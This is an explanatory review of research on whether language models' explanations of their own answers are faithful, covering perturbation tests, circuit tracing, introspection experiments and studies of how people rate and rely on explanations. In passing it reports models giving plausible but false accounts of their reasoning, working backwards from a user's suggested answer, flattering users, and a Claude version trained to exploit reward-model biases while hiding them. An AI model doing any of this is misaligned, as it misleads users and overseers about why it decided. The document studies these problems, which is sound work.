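Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on altered inputs are unsuitable for language models, partly because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a chatbot changes its recommendation in 1 run out of 20 even when the input stays the same, a researcher may wrongly attribute such a change to an edit and fault the chatbot's explanation for not mentioning it.

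Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured random variation in two models' answers by running the unedited input several times. They then calculated how well an ideal observer would do by always predicting the model's most common answer. For Qwen3 32B, this observer would have achieved a gain of 78 per cent, compared with 36 per cent from the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91 and 35 per cent. Random variation therefore limited the possible gain, but most of the shortfall had other causes.

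Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a missing comma or a change in spacing can alter a model's answer, which is a good reason to measure the effect of rewording separately. Before drawing conclusions from an edit to the income in an application, a bank could resubmit the application in several neutral wordings and see how often the recommendation changes.

If a comma changed the recommendation, the comma was a cause, and an explanation that cites only the applicant's income still gives a false impression of how stable the decision was. Trivial edits can also change an answer that a model strongly favours. The word "greyish" overturned an answer to which Qwen2.5-72B had given a probability of 99.8 per cent.

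Their point about unnatural inputs is stronger. Strange text can make a model refuse to answer or behave oddly, and few people will submit a question containing "tutorially". A model that explains its answer to such a question inaccurately might still explain its answers to ordinary questions accurately. The prediction study takes both cases from real data, so it is the better guide to how explanations perform in normal use. Odd edits can still show whether an explanation can be wrong at all.

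Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, models sometimes still identify a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that this can count against an explanation that cites those words, since the answer didn't depend on them.

That inference works only if the model had no other reason that was enough to produce the same answer. If the bank refused anyone with a low income *or* a recent default, removing the default from the applicant's file would not change the refusal, and the test would wrongly count a mention of the default as an error. Changing both facts together would reveal their role. The prediction study allowed two differences at a time partly to capture such interactions, but a real application contains dozens of facts, which make too many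 combinations to test.

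## Evidence from inside the model

Editing the input can show that a model's explanation left something out, but it seldom shows what the model was doing instead. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can also trace the computation that produced an answer and compare it with the explanation, or alter something inside the model and see whether the explanation changes to match.

### How a model added 36 and 59

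In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. The model answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The computation they traced ran along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The researchers had first traced the bare sum, "calc: 36+59=", and they found the same components active when the model answered in the conversation.

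The model's account is a sound justification, because carrying the 1 does give 95 and anyone can check it. It is also partly right about the cause, since the model had memorised the result of adding 6 and 9. But the researchers found no carrying step in the model's computation, so the account as a whole was a rationalisation.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to do sums separately, without such explanations, so the two didn't have to match. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and found another method that schools don't teach. Those models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and apparently add by manipulating the spirals, so the schoolbook explanation would be wrong for them too.

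### How the tracing works

A language model has two main kinds of layer. One kind processes the information at each word, and the other, called attention layers, moves information between words. The artificial neurons in the first kind are hard to interpret because each does several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes how researchers get round this by training a *replacement model* that reproduces the neurons' effects using *features*. These are components that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million features.

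To learn what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it. For arithmetic, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. Then they drew an *attribution graph*, a map of which features influenced which others as the model worked out the answer, and removed the parts that contributed little.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it only suggests what the original model does. The researchers test what it suggests by changing features in the original. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas are active before it answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

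The researchers ran a similar test on the feature for adding a 6 and a 9. This feature was active in a list of academic references, where the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label "adds a 6 and a 9" describes what the feature does.

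These labels are people's descriptions of internal activity, and they can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues guard against this by choosing the labels and grouping the features before they measure the effects of suppressing those features. They still call the labels very rough.

#### What the tracing leaves out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graph covers a small part of what the model did. Its "error nodes" stand for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The model might therefore have carried a digit in a step the graph doesn't show, although the two paths they found account for the answer without it.

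The original method also did not explain the attention layers' behaviour. It could show that information from one word affected the answer, but not why the model had drawn on that word. In a case like the loan officer's, a trace might show that her manager's remark affected the recommendation, but not why the model gave it any weight. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to explain attention in terms of features.

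Tracing is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan application with supporting documents might contain thousands of words.

### Accounts that match the computation

Other cases in the same study came out differently from the addition case. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The researchers asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

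The prompt did not contain the word "pre-eclampsia", but features for the condition were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of bile disorders, which the model had also represented as a possibility. So the explanation named something that had led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues caution that this was a textbook case and that the graph was only a partial account.

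Written reasoning varied in the same way. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model's steps matched the trace, which included the square root of 64. On another, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the trace showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new one, whereas the square root in the first problem stayed at 8 whatever the user suggested.

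Both pieces of reasoning look like honest working. The researchers could tell them apart partly because they already suspected the hint, and they acknowledge that an auditor without that suspicion would find this harder.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the problem is not limited to a few bad explanations but comes from how language models produce them. A language model produces an answer by predicting one piece of text after another. When asked to explain that answer, it runs again and predicts the text of an explanation. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the model's parameters, training data or internal activity while it was answering. If the model has no access to these, its explanation cannot reflect them.

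Sarkar even objects to calling such texts rationalisations, because the word suggests that the model first examined its own workings. He calls them "exoplanations" because they remain outside the output they are about. One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

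Like Herrewijnen and colleagues, he still thinks such texts can help a user judge an answer. He suggests that a chatbot should first admit that it cannot explain its own behaviour.

However, this argument does not establish what information a model uses when it predicts the text of its explanation. Attention layers carry information forward from earlier words, so a model writing an explanation could in principle draw on its internal states from when it wrote the answer. Sarkar's conclusion depends on the *if* condition. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who adopt his argument, conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely. Experiments are needed to establish whether any information from those earlier states reaches the explanation.

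### Models that predict their own behaviour

One approach is to look for facts that a model can report about itself but an outsider with the same evidence cannot. The earlier prediction experiments found a small advantage of this sort for self-explanations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this advantage with much simpler questions.

Binder and colleagues asked a model, for instance, what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the completion separately to check the prediction.

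Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If Llama's only knowledge of its own behaviour came from the examples, GPT-4o should have predicted that behaviour at least as well as Llama did.

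On sets of questions that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour, by 49.4 per cent to 36.6 per cent, which rules out the explanation that one model was simply better at the task. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent.

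In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Its predictions had partly shifted with its behaviour, which would not have happened if it had relied on memorised facts about itself.

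These results are respectable, but nobody needs a model to do these tasks because, as Binder and colleagues admit, it is easy to find out how a model would complete a phrase by running it. The models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. And they had no advantage in predicting whether pressure would change their answer, which is the question that would interest a loan officer most. Llama correctly predicted whether it would switch its answer on hearing "Are you sure?" 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5 per cent of the time.

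*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two more doubts. First, Binder and colleagues had to train their models before any advantage appeared, so ordinary models may lack the ability. Second, two models that happen to behave alike will predict each other well, which complicates the comparison. The paper accounted for how similar the models' internal predictions were and found no sign of introspection about grammar and other knowledge of language.

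Even where the advantage is real, it may have little to do with access to the reasons for an output. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes what it would write and then extracts the second letter. This requires the model to produce its usual output, but not to have any information about how it does so. A shopper could likewise predict that she would choose the stockings on the far right without knowing that their position attracted her.

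### Planted concepts

A more direct test is to put a concept into the model's internal activity and ask the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, then added that pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The conversation contained no clue to the concept, so if the model named it, the information must have come from its internal activity.

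Some models did name it, but not often. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so most reliably. A published summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the strongest model's success rate as about 20 per cent of trials. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

A model asked about strange thoughts might claim to have some even when nothing has been planted. Macar, Yang and colleagues tested for this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* by also asking models when they had planted no concept. The models never reported a planted concept in that condition, and they detected real ones at a moderate rate across many different prompts. Detection worked best when the model was playing the assistant character that developers train it to adopt, so the ability seems to come largely from that training rather than from the earlier training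 on text.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment extensively on large models that anyone can download, and found that they could often tell that something had happened without being able to tell what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. The models needed to write less text to detect a planted concept than to name it correctly, and wrong guesses came sooner than right ones.

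Together, these experiments show that information about a model's internal states can sometimes reach its reports. Lederman and Mahowald's result also suggests how a model with some access to its internal states might still give a false explanation. It might detect that something influenced its answer, then fill in a likely-sounding cause, producing an explanation that looks sincere but is wrong. This is a conjecture, because a planted concept is an artificial disturbance, whereas the influences on a loan recommendation are part of the model's normal working.

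### Reports that change with the wording

Even if models have some access to their states, their reports might also depend on other things. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four commercial models a task they could not complete, because the system they had to submit data to rejected every submission with a new complaint. With each action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

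In the main condition, the model could also use a tool described as a way to reset its internal state whenever it noticed strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the tool only reported that the system was working normally. The table gives the average change in the rating from the use of each tool to the next action.

| Model | "Reset" tool | Neutral tool |
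|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Across the four models, the reset tool lowered the rating by 1.17 points, although the task was still just as impossible. The models chose when to use the tools, so they might have used them when distress was at its peak and the ratings would have fallen anyway. The neutral tool controls for this, but rather weakly for two of the models, since Opus used it only 10 times and Gemini 11. The difference between the tools was not statistically significant for GPT-5.1, whose ratings started low and had little room to fall.

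Szeider then varied the wording. A soothing description with a neutral reply from the tool had about the same effect as the full version, so most of the effect came from the description. In another variant, he told the models to ignore such language and rate only the task's progress. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

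The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, which would make the reports unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something inside them, which they then reported accurately, as a patient who takes a sugar pill may truly feel less pain. Szeider points out that behaviour alone cannot decide between these explanations. Someone would have to measure the internal state along with the report, as the experiments with planted concepts do.

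The practical result is the same for a person relying on the model, because the rating did not indicate how the task was going. Szeider suggests testing other reports the same way, for example by showing a model a meaningless "calibration complete" message and checking whether its stated confidence rises. A bank that uses a chatbot's stated confidence to decide which applications a human reviews would benefit from running this test. The rating experiment is weaker evidence about reasons, because the models rated their state and did not explain a decision. Their verbal descriptions of that state did not change significantly.

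### From a state to a whole decision

A model that could report its internal states perfectly would still have to identify which of them produced the decision and how much each contributed. The tracing studies show that this can be complicated even for a one-word answer.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. One of these supposed biases was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose them when asked. When the researchers asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate".

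Features representing the biases pushed the model towards this answer, but only weakly. Paths that didn't involve these features had a stronger effect, apparently because training had also given the model a simple habit of suggesting chocolate whenever food came up. Yet suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". So "I was trying to please the reward model" and "I always suggest chocolate" would each have correctly described a cause, but neither would have been a complete explanation.

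Lindsey and colleagues found several paths of this kind at work in almost every prompt they examined. A chatbot that recommends refusing a loan might accurately report that it was representing the applicant's default, while her postcode and the manager's remark also made it more likely to recommend refusal. The experiments on introspection do not show that a model could tell how much each of these contributed, because they did not ask what part a state had played in a decision. Binder and colleagues asked models what they would do, and Lindsey asked whether a concept was present.

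The pre-eclampsia case comes closest to a verified explanation, because the researchers found the internal state described in the model's explanation and changed the answer by suppressing it. That established one cause, which would be enough for a doctor who wanted to know whether the suspected diagnosis affected the answer. Ruling out an improper cause would have required a much more complete trace than anyone can yet produce. The loan applicant can't run these checks herself, because they require access to the model's internal numbers, which the developers of most commercial models keep private.

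## Ratings and questionnaires: what people think of the explanations they get

The loan applicant can at least tell the bank what she thinks of the explanation it sent her. Questionnaires are a quick and cheap way to collect such opinions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites reviews which found that many studies of explanations rely heavily on users' own reports of satisfaction, trust and confidence.

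### Checklists and scales

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents two questionnaires. Researchers who did not build the system fill in the *goodness checklist*, which has seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an explanation is detailed enough and whether it helps the reader know how to use the tool. On the *satisfaction scale*, people who have used the system rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with eight statements, such as that the explanation seems complete or that it lets them judge when to trust the tool.

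The checklist and the scale are worded very similarly, but the checklist is used to judge the text, and the scale to record the reader's experience. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. They hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to real understanding and better decisions, and they recommend measuring both separately from satisfaction.

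Neither instrument includes a question about whether the explanation is true. One statement on the scale mentions accuracy, but it is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the *tool* is. If the bank had refused the applicant because of a postcode error but blamed her income, she could still honestly give its letter top marks.

There is little evidence that the scale works. Thirty-five people at a meeting of AI researchers mostly agreed that the statements belonged on it. Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The maximum score for eight statements worth up to 5 points each is 40, so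 the volunteers must have used a longer version of the scale or a different scoring method. They may also have known enough about cars and phones to spot the mistakes, whereas an applicant knows nothing about the inside of the bank's model.

Asking people to rate more qualities of an explanation may not add much information. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for trust, completeness, fairness and other qualities, and most of the average ratings rose and fell together. Some explanations may have been better in every way, or people may have formed one general impression and repeated it for each quality. In the second case, designers couldn't learn much about fairness from a high fairness rating. The question about complexity was more helpful because its scale ran from "too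 simple" to "too complex", so designers could see which way to change an explanation.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve qualities of a good explanation. Two are easy to confuse. Correctness is agreement with the model, while coherence is agreement with what the reader already believes. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) matches qualities like these with ways to measure them. It lists questionnaires for satisfaction and trust, but technical checks for correctness, such as replacing the model's learned numbers with random ones.

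The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under its principles, a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, the intended readers should be able to understand the explanation, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. A questionnaire for users can test only one of these requirements, whether they understood the explanation.

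### Comparing explanations with human ones

Researchers measure an explanation's plausibility either by asking people how convincing it is or by comparing it with one that a person wrote for the same answer. In the second method, a closer match counts as more plausible.

Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise both ratings and comparison with a reference explanation. Ratings depend on who gives them, since medical terms may impress a patient while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. People also often explain the same decision differently. Two people who both classify a message as hate speech may give different reasons because of their backgrounds, so a model scored against a single reference explanation will lose marks for giving a different reason that is just as good.

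A more basic problem for anyone who wants a causal explanation is that a human-written explanation shows how a *person* might reach the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would have matched a schoolteacher's almost perfectly, although it was a rationalisation. Explanations that match human ones more closely can even be less faithful, as they were in one of Kalyvas and colleagues' conditions.

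People often found language models' self-explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were incorrect, according to two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite. This may be partly because models tend to agree with their users and flatter them.

### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can have an effect without telling people anything new. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier. Some people heard a real reason, and others heard only that the person had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier. This kind of empty reason, which researchers call *placebic*, worked about as well as the real one when the request was small, but didn't help when it was larger. Langer and colleagues concluded that people think carefully about the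 content of a reason only when something prompts them to.

Shymanski and colleagues summarise later experiments with AI systems, which had mixed results. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested a system that recommended healthy choices. Users trusted it more when it explained its recommendations, and empty explanations raised their trust as much as real ones. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had. Nourani and colleagues showed users of an image classifier highlights on the images, and meaningful highlights led to different levels of confidence than meaningless ones. People may have been harder to fool there because anyone can see when a highlight misses the object in a picture.

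Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment with 189 Americans. Participants had to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing their state pension to get the most money over their lives. They practised on ten problems and saw the best age after each one. One group received no explanations. Another received informative explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should wait because the monthly payments will be larger. A third received empty ones, for example that filing at 70 would give this person the most benefits in the long run. Everyone then did ten more problems without explanations, for a bonus.

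| Group | Average error on the final problems, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.05 |
| Informative explanation | 2.52 |

People learned more from the informative explanations than from the empty ones. Those who got informative explanations earned significantly higher bonuses than those who got none, but the difference in error was not quite significant, so the abstract's claim that this group significantly outperformed the others is a little too strong.

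The two groups that received explanations were nevertheless about equally satisfied with the AI agent, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. This is the study's main evidence against satisfaction ratings, but the wording of the questions weakens it. Participants rated three statements about the agent. Two were about whether they had enjoyed it or enjoyed working with it, and only one mentioned its explanations. A separate set of statements asked whether the explanations had helped. The informative group gave these somewhat higher ratings, but the study was too small to show whether the difference was real. Asking people whether they like an agent is clearly a poor test of its explanations, and asking about the explanations more directly might work better.

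Even the pointed question was flawed, because people answered it after seeing their results. Those who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between error and rating was −0.32), but some of them may have given the explanations credit for a good score. Shymanski and colleagues also think the ratings reflected how well people had done more than which explanations they had received.

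People also misjudge their own understanding. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which users who saw explanations of individual decisions overestimated how well they understood the system, especially if they lacked expertise. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. Researchers who have to rely on self-reports could therefore get more realistic ones by giving a test first.

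The empty explanations in the pension experiment were at least true. A detailed but false explanation should be harder to detect, because it gives readers something specific to believe and they can't check it against the model.

### An unfavourable court decision

Ratings are better evidence of how an explanation makes people feel than of how good it is. In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group received a background account of how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation.

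Both kinds of explanation made people trust the decision more, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, UCD Smurfit School's press release about the study. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Affective trust, a more emotional confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the background account and to 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation. People who received an explanation were still more inclined to appeal than not, and their trust was only around the middle of the scale.

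The researchers present this as a benefit. People care about how a court treats them as well as whether they win, and an explanation can show that the court takes them seriously. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. That figure is tentative because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not feelings of respect. Someone with a good general impression of the court might report both more respect and more trust.

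Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrow the gap. In their experiments, the advantage of human judges had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the judge understood the person's point of view. If explanations make a court seem fairer by making it seem more accurate, people are treating them as evidence of accuracy. But an explanation of how a system works is weak evidence that the system is accurate, and an invented explanation is no evidence of it.

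The fall in the intention to appeal is more worrying, because appeals exist to correct mistakes. The background account contained nothing about the person's own case, so it couldn't help anyone judge whether the court had made a mistake. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did. This fits the warning by Wasserman Rozen and colleagues that explanations of machine decisions mainly strengthen the authority of whoever makes them.

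The drop would be defensible if it came mostly from people with weak cases. Someone who learns that a system is reliable has good reason to expect an appeal to fail, and hopeless appeals waste people's money. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants a correct decision and others a wrong one. A useful explanation would discourage appeals against the correct decision and encourage them against the wrong one. The averages that UCD Smurfit School reports can't be used to tell whether the explanation did this. The study also had no group with an empty explanation, so any polite paragraph about the AI might have had the same effect.

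Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that to decide whether and how to contest a decision, people need to know what the system is for and how the institution uses it, as well as how it processes their data. A questionnaire could test this more directly than a trust scale by asking people which part of the decision they could challenge and on what grounds.

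Real litigants may also react differently from people who imagine losing. In an online experiment with 929 participants, the psychologist Pfeuffer and co-workers varied how transparent an AI system was and whether it gave people what they wanted. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of how fair participants thought the system was and how much they trusted it. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process had affected an individual whose case went through it in the UK, so nobody seems to have tested how explanations affect people with real cases there.

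### AI models in place of human raters

Recruiting hundreds of people for each new explanation method is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried asking AI models instead. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier experiments with people. In one, people had rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to watch a film after reading why a system had recommended it. In another, they had used the same scale to rate how willing they would be to follow a plan for getting a loan after a refusal. The other three measured how well people did a task with different kinds of explanation.

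Kenny and colleagues didn't expect the models to give the same scores as people. They wanted to know whether models would put the explanations in the same order, which is enough for a designer who has to choose one. Suppose people's average ratings of explanations A and B are μ(A) and μ(B), and the model's averages differ from these by errors ε(A) and ε(B). The model is certain to put them in the right order if

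|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|

If people rate explanation A 5.0 and explanation B 4.0, and a model overrates A by 1.2 and B by 1.5, the model's ratings are 6.2 and 5.5. Both are too high, but A still ranks first. If people had rated B 4.8, the same errors would give 6.2 and 6.3, and the model would choose the wrong explanation. A model's choice is therefore more reliable when people strongly prefer one explanation than when their ratings are close.

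The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same as people's and −1 if it is reversed. Averaged over the five experiments, the correlations for the 14 models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini, with an overall average of 0.65. Agreement was highest on film recommendations, at 0.76.

These results are less impressive than they look, because three of the experiments compared only three conditions. Three conditions can come in six orders, and half of those correlate positively with any given order, so a model that answered at random would get a positive score half the time. Some of the agreement is too strong to be chance. In an experiment on teaching, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, which each had a one-in-six chance of doing at random. But Kenny and colleagues treat the human order as fixed. People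 in that experiment scored 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent in the three conditions, so new participants might easily have produced a different order.

In the loan experiment, where the average correlation was 0.51, the researchers made up 200 plans for 39 refused applicants from German credit data because the original materials were unavailable. They didn't compare models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans. They checked whether models were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, as people in the original Japanese study tended to be. All the models were, to varying degrees. That preference is sensible, but it doesn't show which of two equally demanding plans applicants would follow, which a bank would also want to know.

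Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to supplement tests with people, for example to decide which explanations are worth testing. They suggest starting with about 100 responses from a model, because a sample of that size preserved about 93 per cent of the comparisons found in the full data. More responses make the model's ranking more stable but no closer to the human ranking.

An AI model that imitated human raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. If people are as satisfied with an empty explanation as with an informative one, the model will rate the two equally. A court that wants to know whether people feel respected will still have to ask people who have something to lose.

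### When to ask for a rating

Ratings are the right measure when the person giving them knows more than anyone else about what is being rated. The applicant is the best judge of whether the bank's letter was clear to her, whether its tone was insulting and which of her questions it left unanswered. If many applicants say that they don't know what to do next, the bank should rewrite the letter, even if it is accurate.

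Ratings can also help the bank choose between explanations that it has already checked against its system. When several are correct, as with the loan rule, the applicant's preference is a good reason to pick one.

Ratings mislead when a bank uses them to decide whether an explanation is true or whether an applicant was right to accept her refusal. If the bank tried several refusal letters and kept the one with the highest satisfaction score or the fewest complaints, it could end up choosing a convincing rationalisation. Before relying on such scores, the bank could show volunteers invented refusals, including one with an empty explanation and one with an explanation it knows to be false. If the volunteers rate these as highly as the true explanations, the scores can't help the bank choose between an honest letter and a dishonest one.

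## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

A loan officer can find an explanation clear and convincing and still make the wrong decision. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people cases whose right answers the researchers already know and counting the mistakes. One group sees only the system's output, such as "refuse", and another group also sees an explanation.

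Experiments on explanations need a group that sees the AI's recommendations without explanations. Otherwise, if people decide better with explained recommendations than with no help, the improvement may have come from the recommendations alone. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan and colleagues compared people who had no AI help, people who saw only the AI's predictions, and people who saw predictions with explanations. Seeing the predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

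These experiments concern the loan officer's decision whether to rely on an AI system's output. They provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps the applicant contest a refusal or get a loan next year.

### Measuring reliance

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people have become better at recognising errors. Suppose the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and the officer accepts a share *a* of its right recommendations and a share *b* of its wrong ones. If she can only approve or refuse, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision, so

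accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Say she accepts 80 per cent of right recommendations and 50 per cent of wrong ones. The bank then adds explanations that make her more trusting, and she accepts 90 and 60 per cent. She is no better at telling right from wrong, because the gap between the two rates is still 30 points. What happens to her accuracy depends on the system:

| How often the system is right | Her accuracy before | Her accuracy after |
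|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% | 59% | 55% |

When an AI system is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to accept its outputs looks like a success, because accepting them usually leads to the right decision. Researchers therefore count how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, and some choose cases so that the system is wrong half the time.

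Many experiments also ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names four possible outcomes when the first decision and the advice conflict:

| First decision | Advice | The officer keeps her decision | The officer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

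In some experiments, participants make a decision on their own, then see the AI's advice and can change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts 20 studies that used this sequence and 4 that showed the advice from the start. The sequence shows who changed their mind, but if a participant's first decision already agrees with the advice, researchers can't tell whether she relied on it. The sequence may also alter behaviour. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that people can become anchored to their first answer and engage less with the AI. A loan officer who normally sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the file might behave differently from a volunteer who has already committed to an answer.

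### The pooled results

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or quality, analysts convert each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

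Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found no clear benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. They suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on which parts of a task people and machines should each do.

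That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The analysis compared experiments with and without explanations, which also differed in their tasks, systems and participants. It also grouped good and bad explanations together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that an explanation's effect depends on factors like the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

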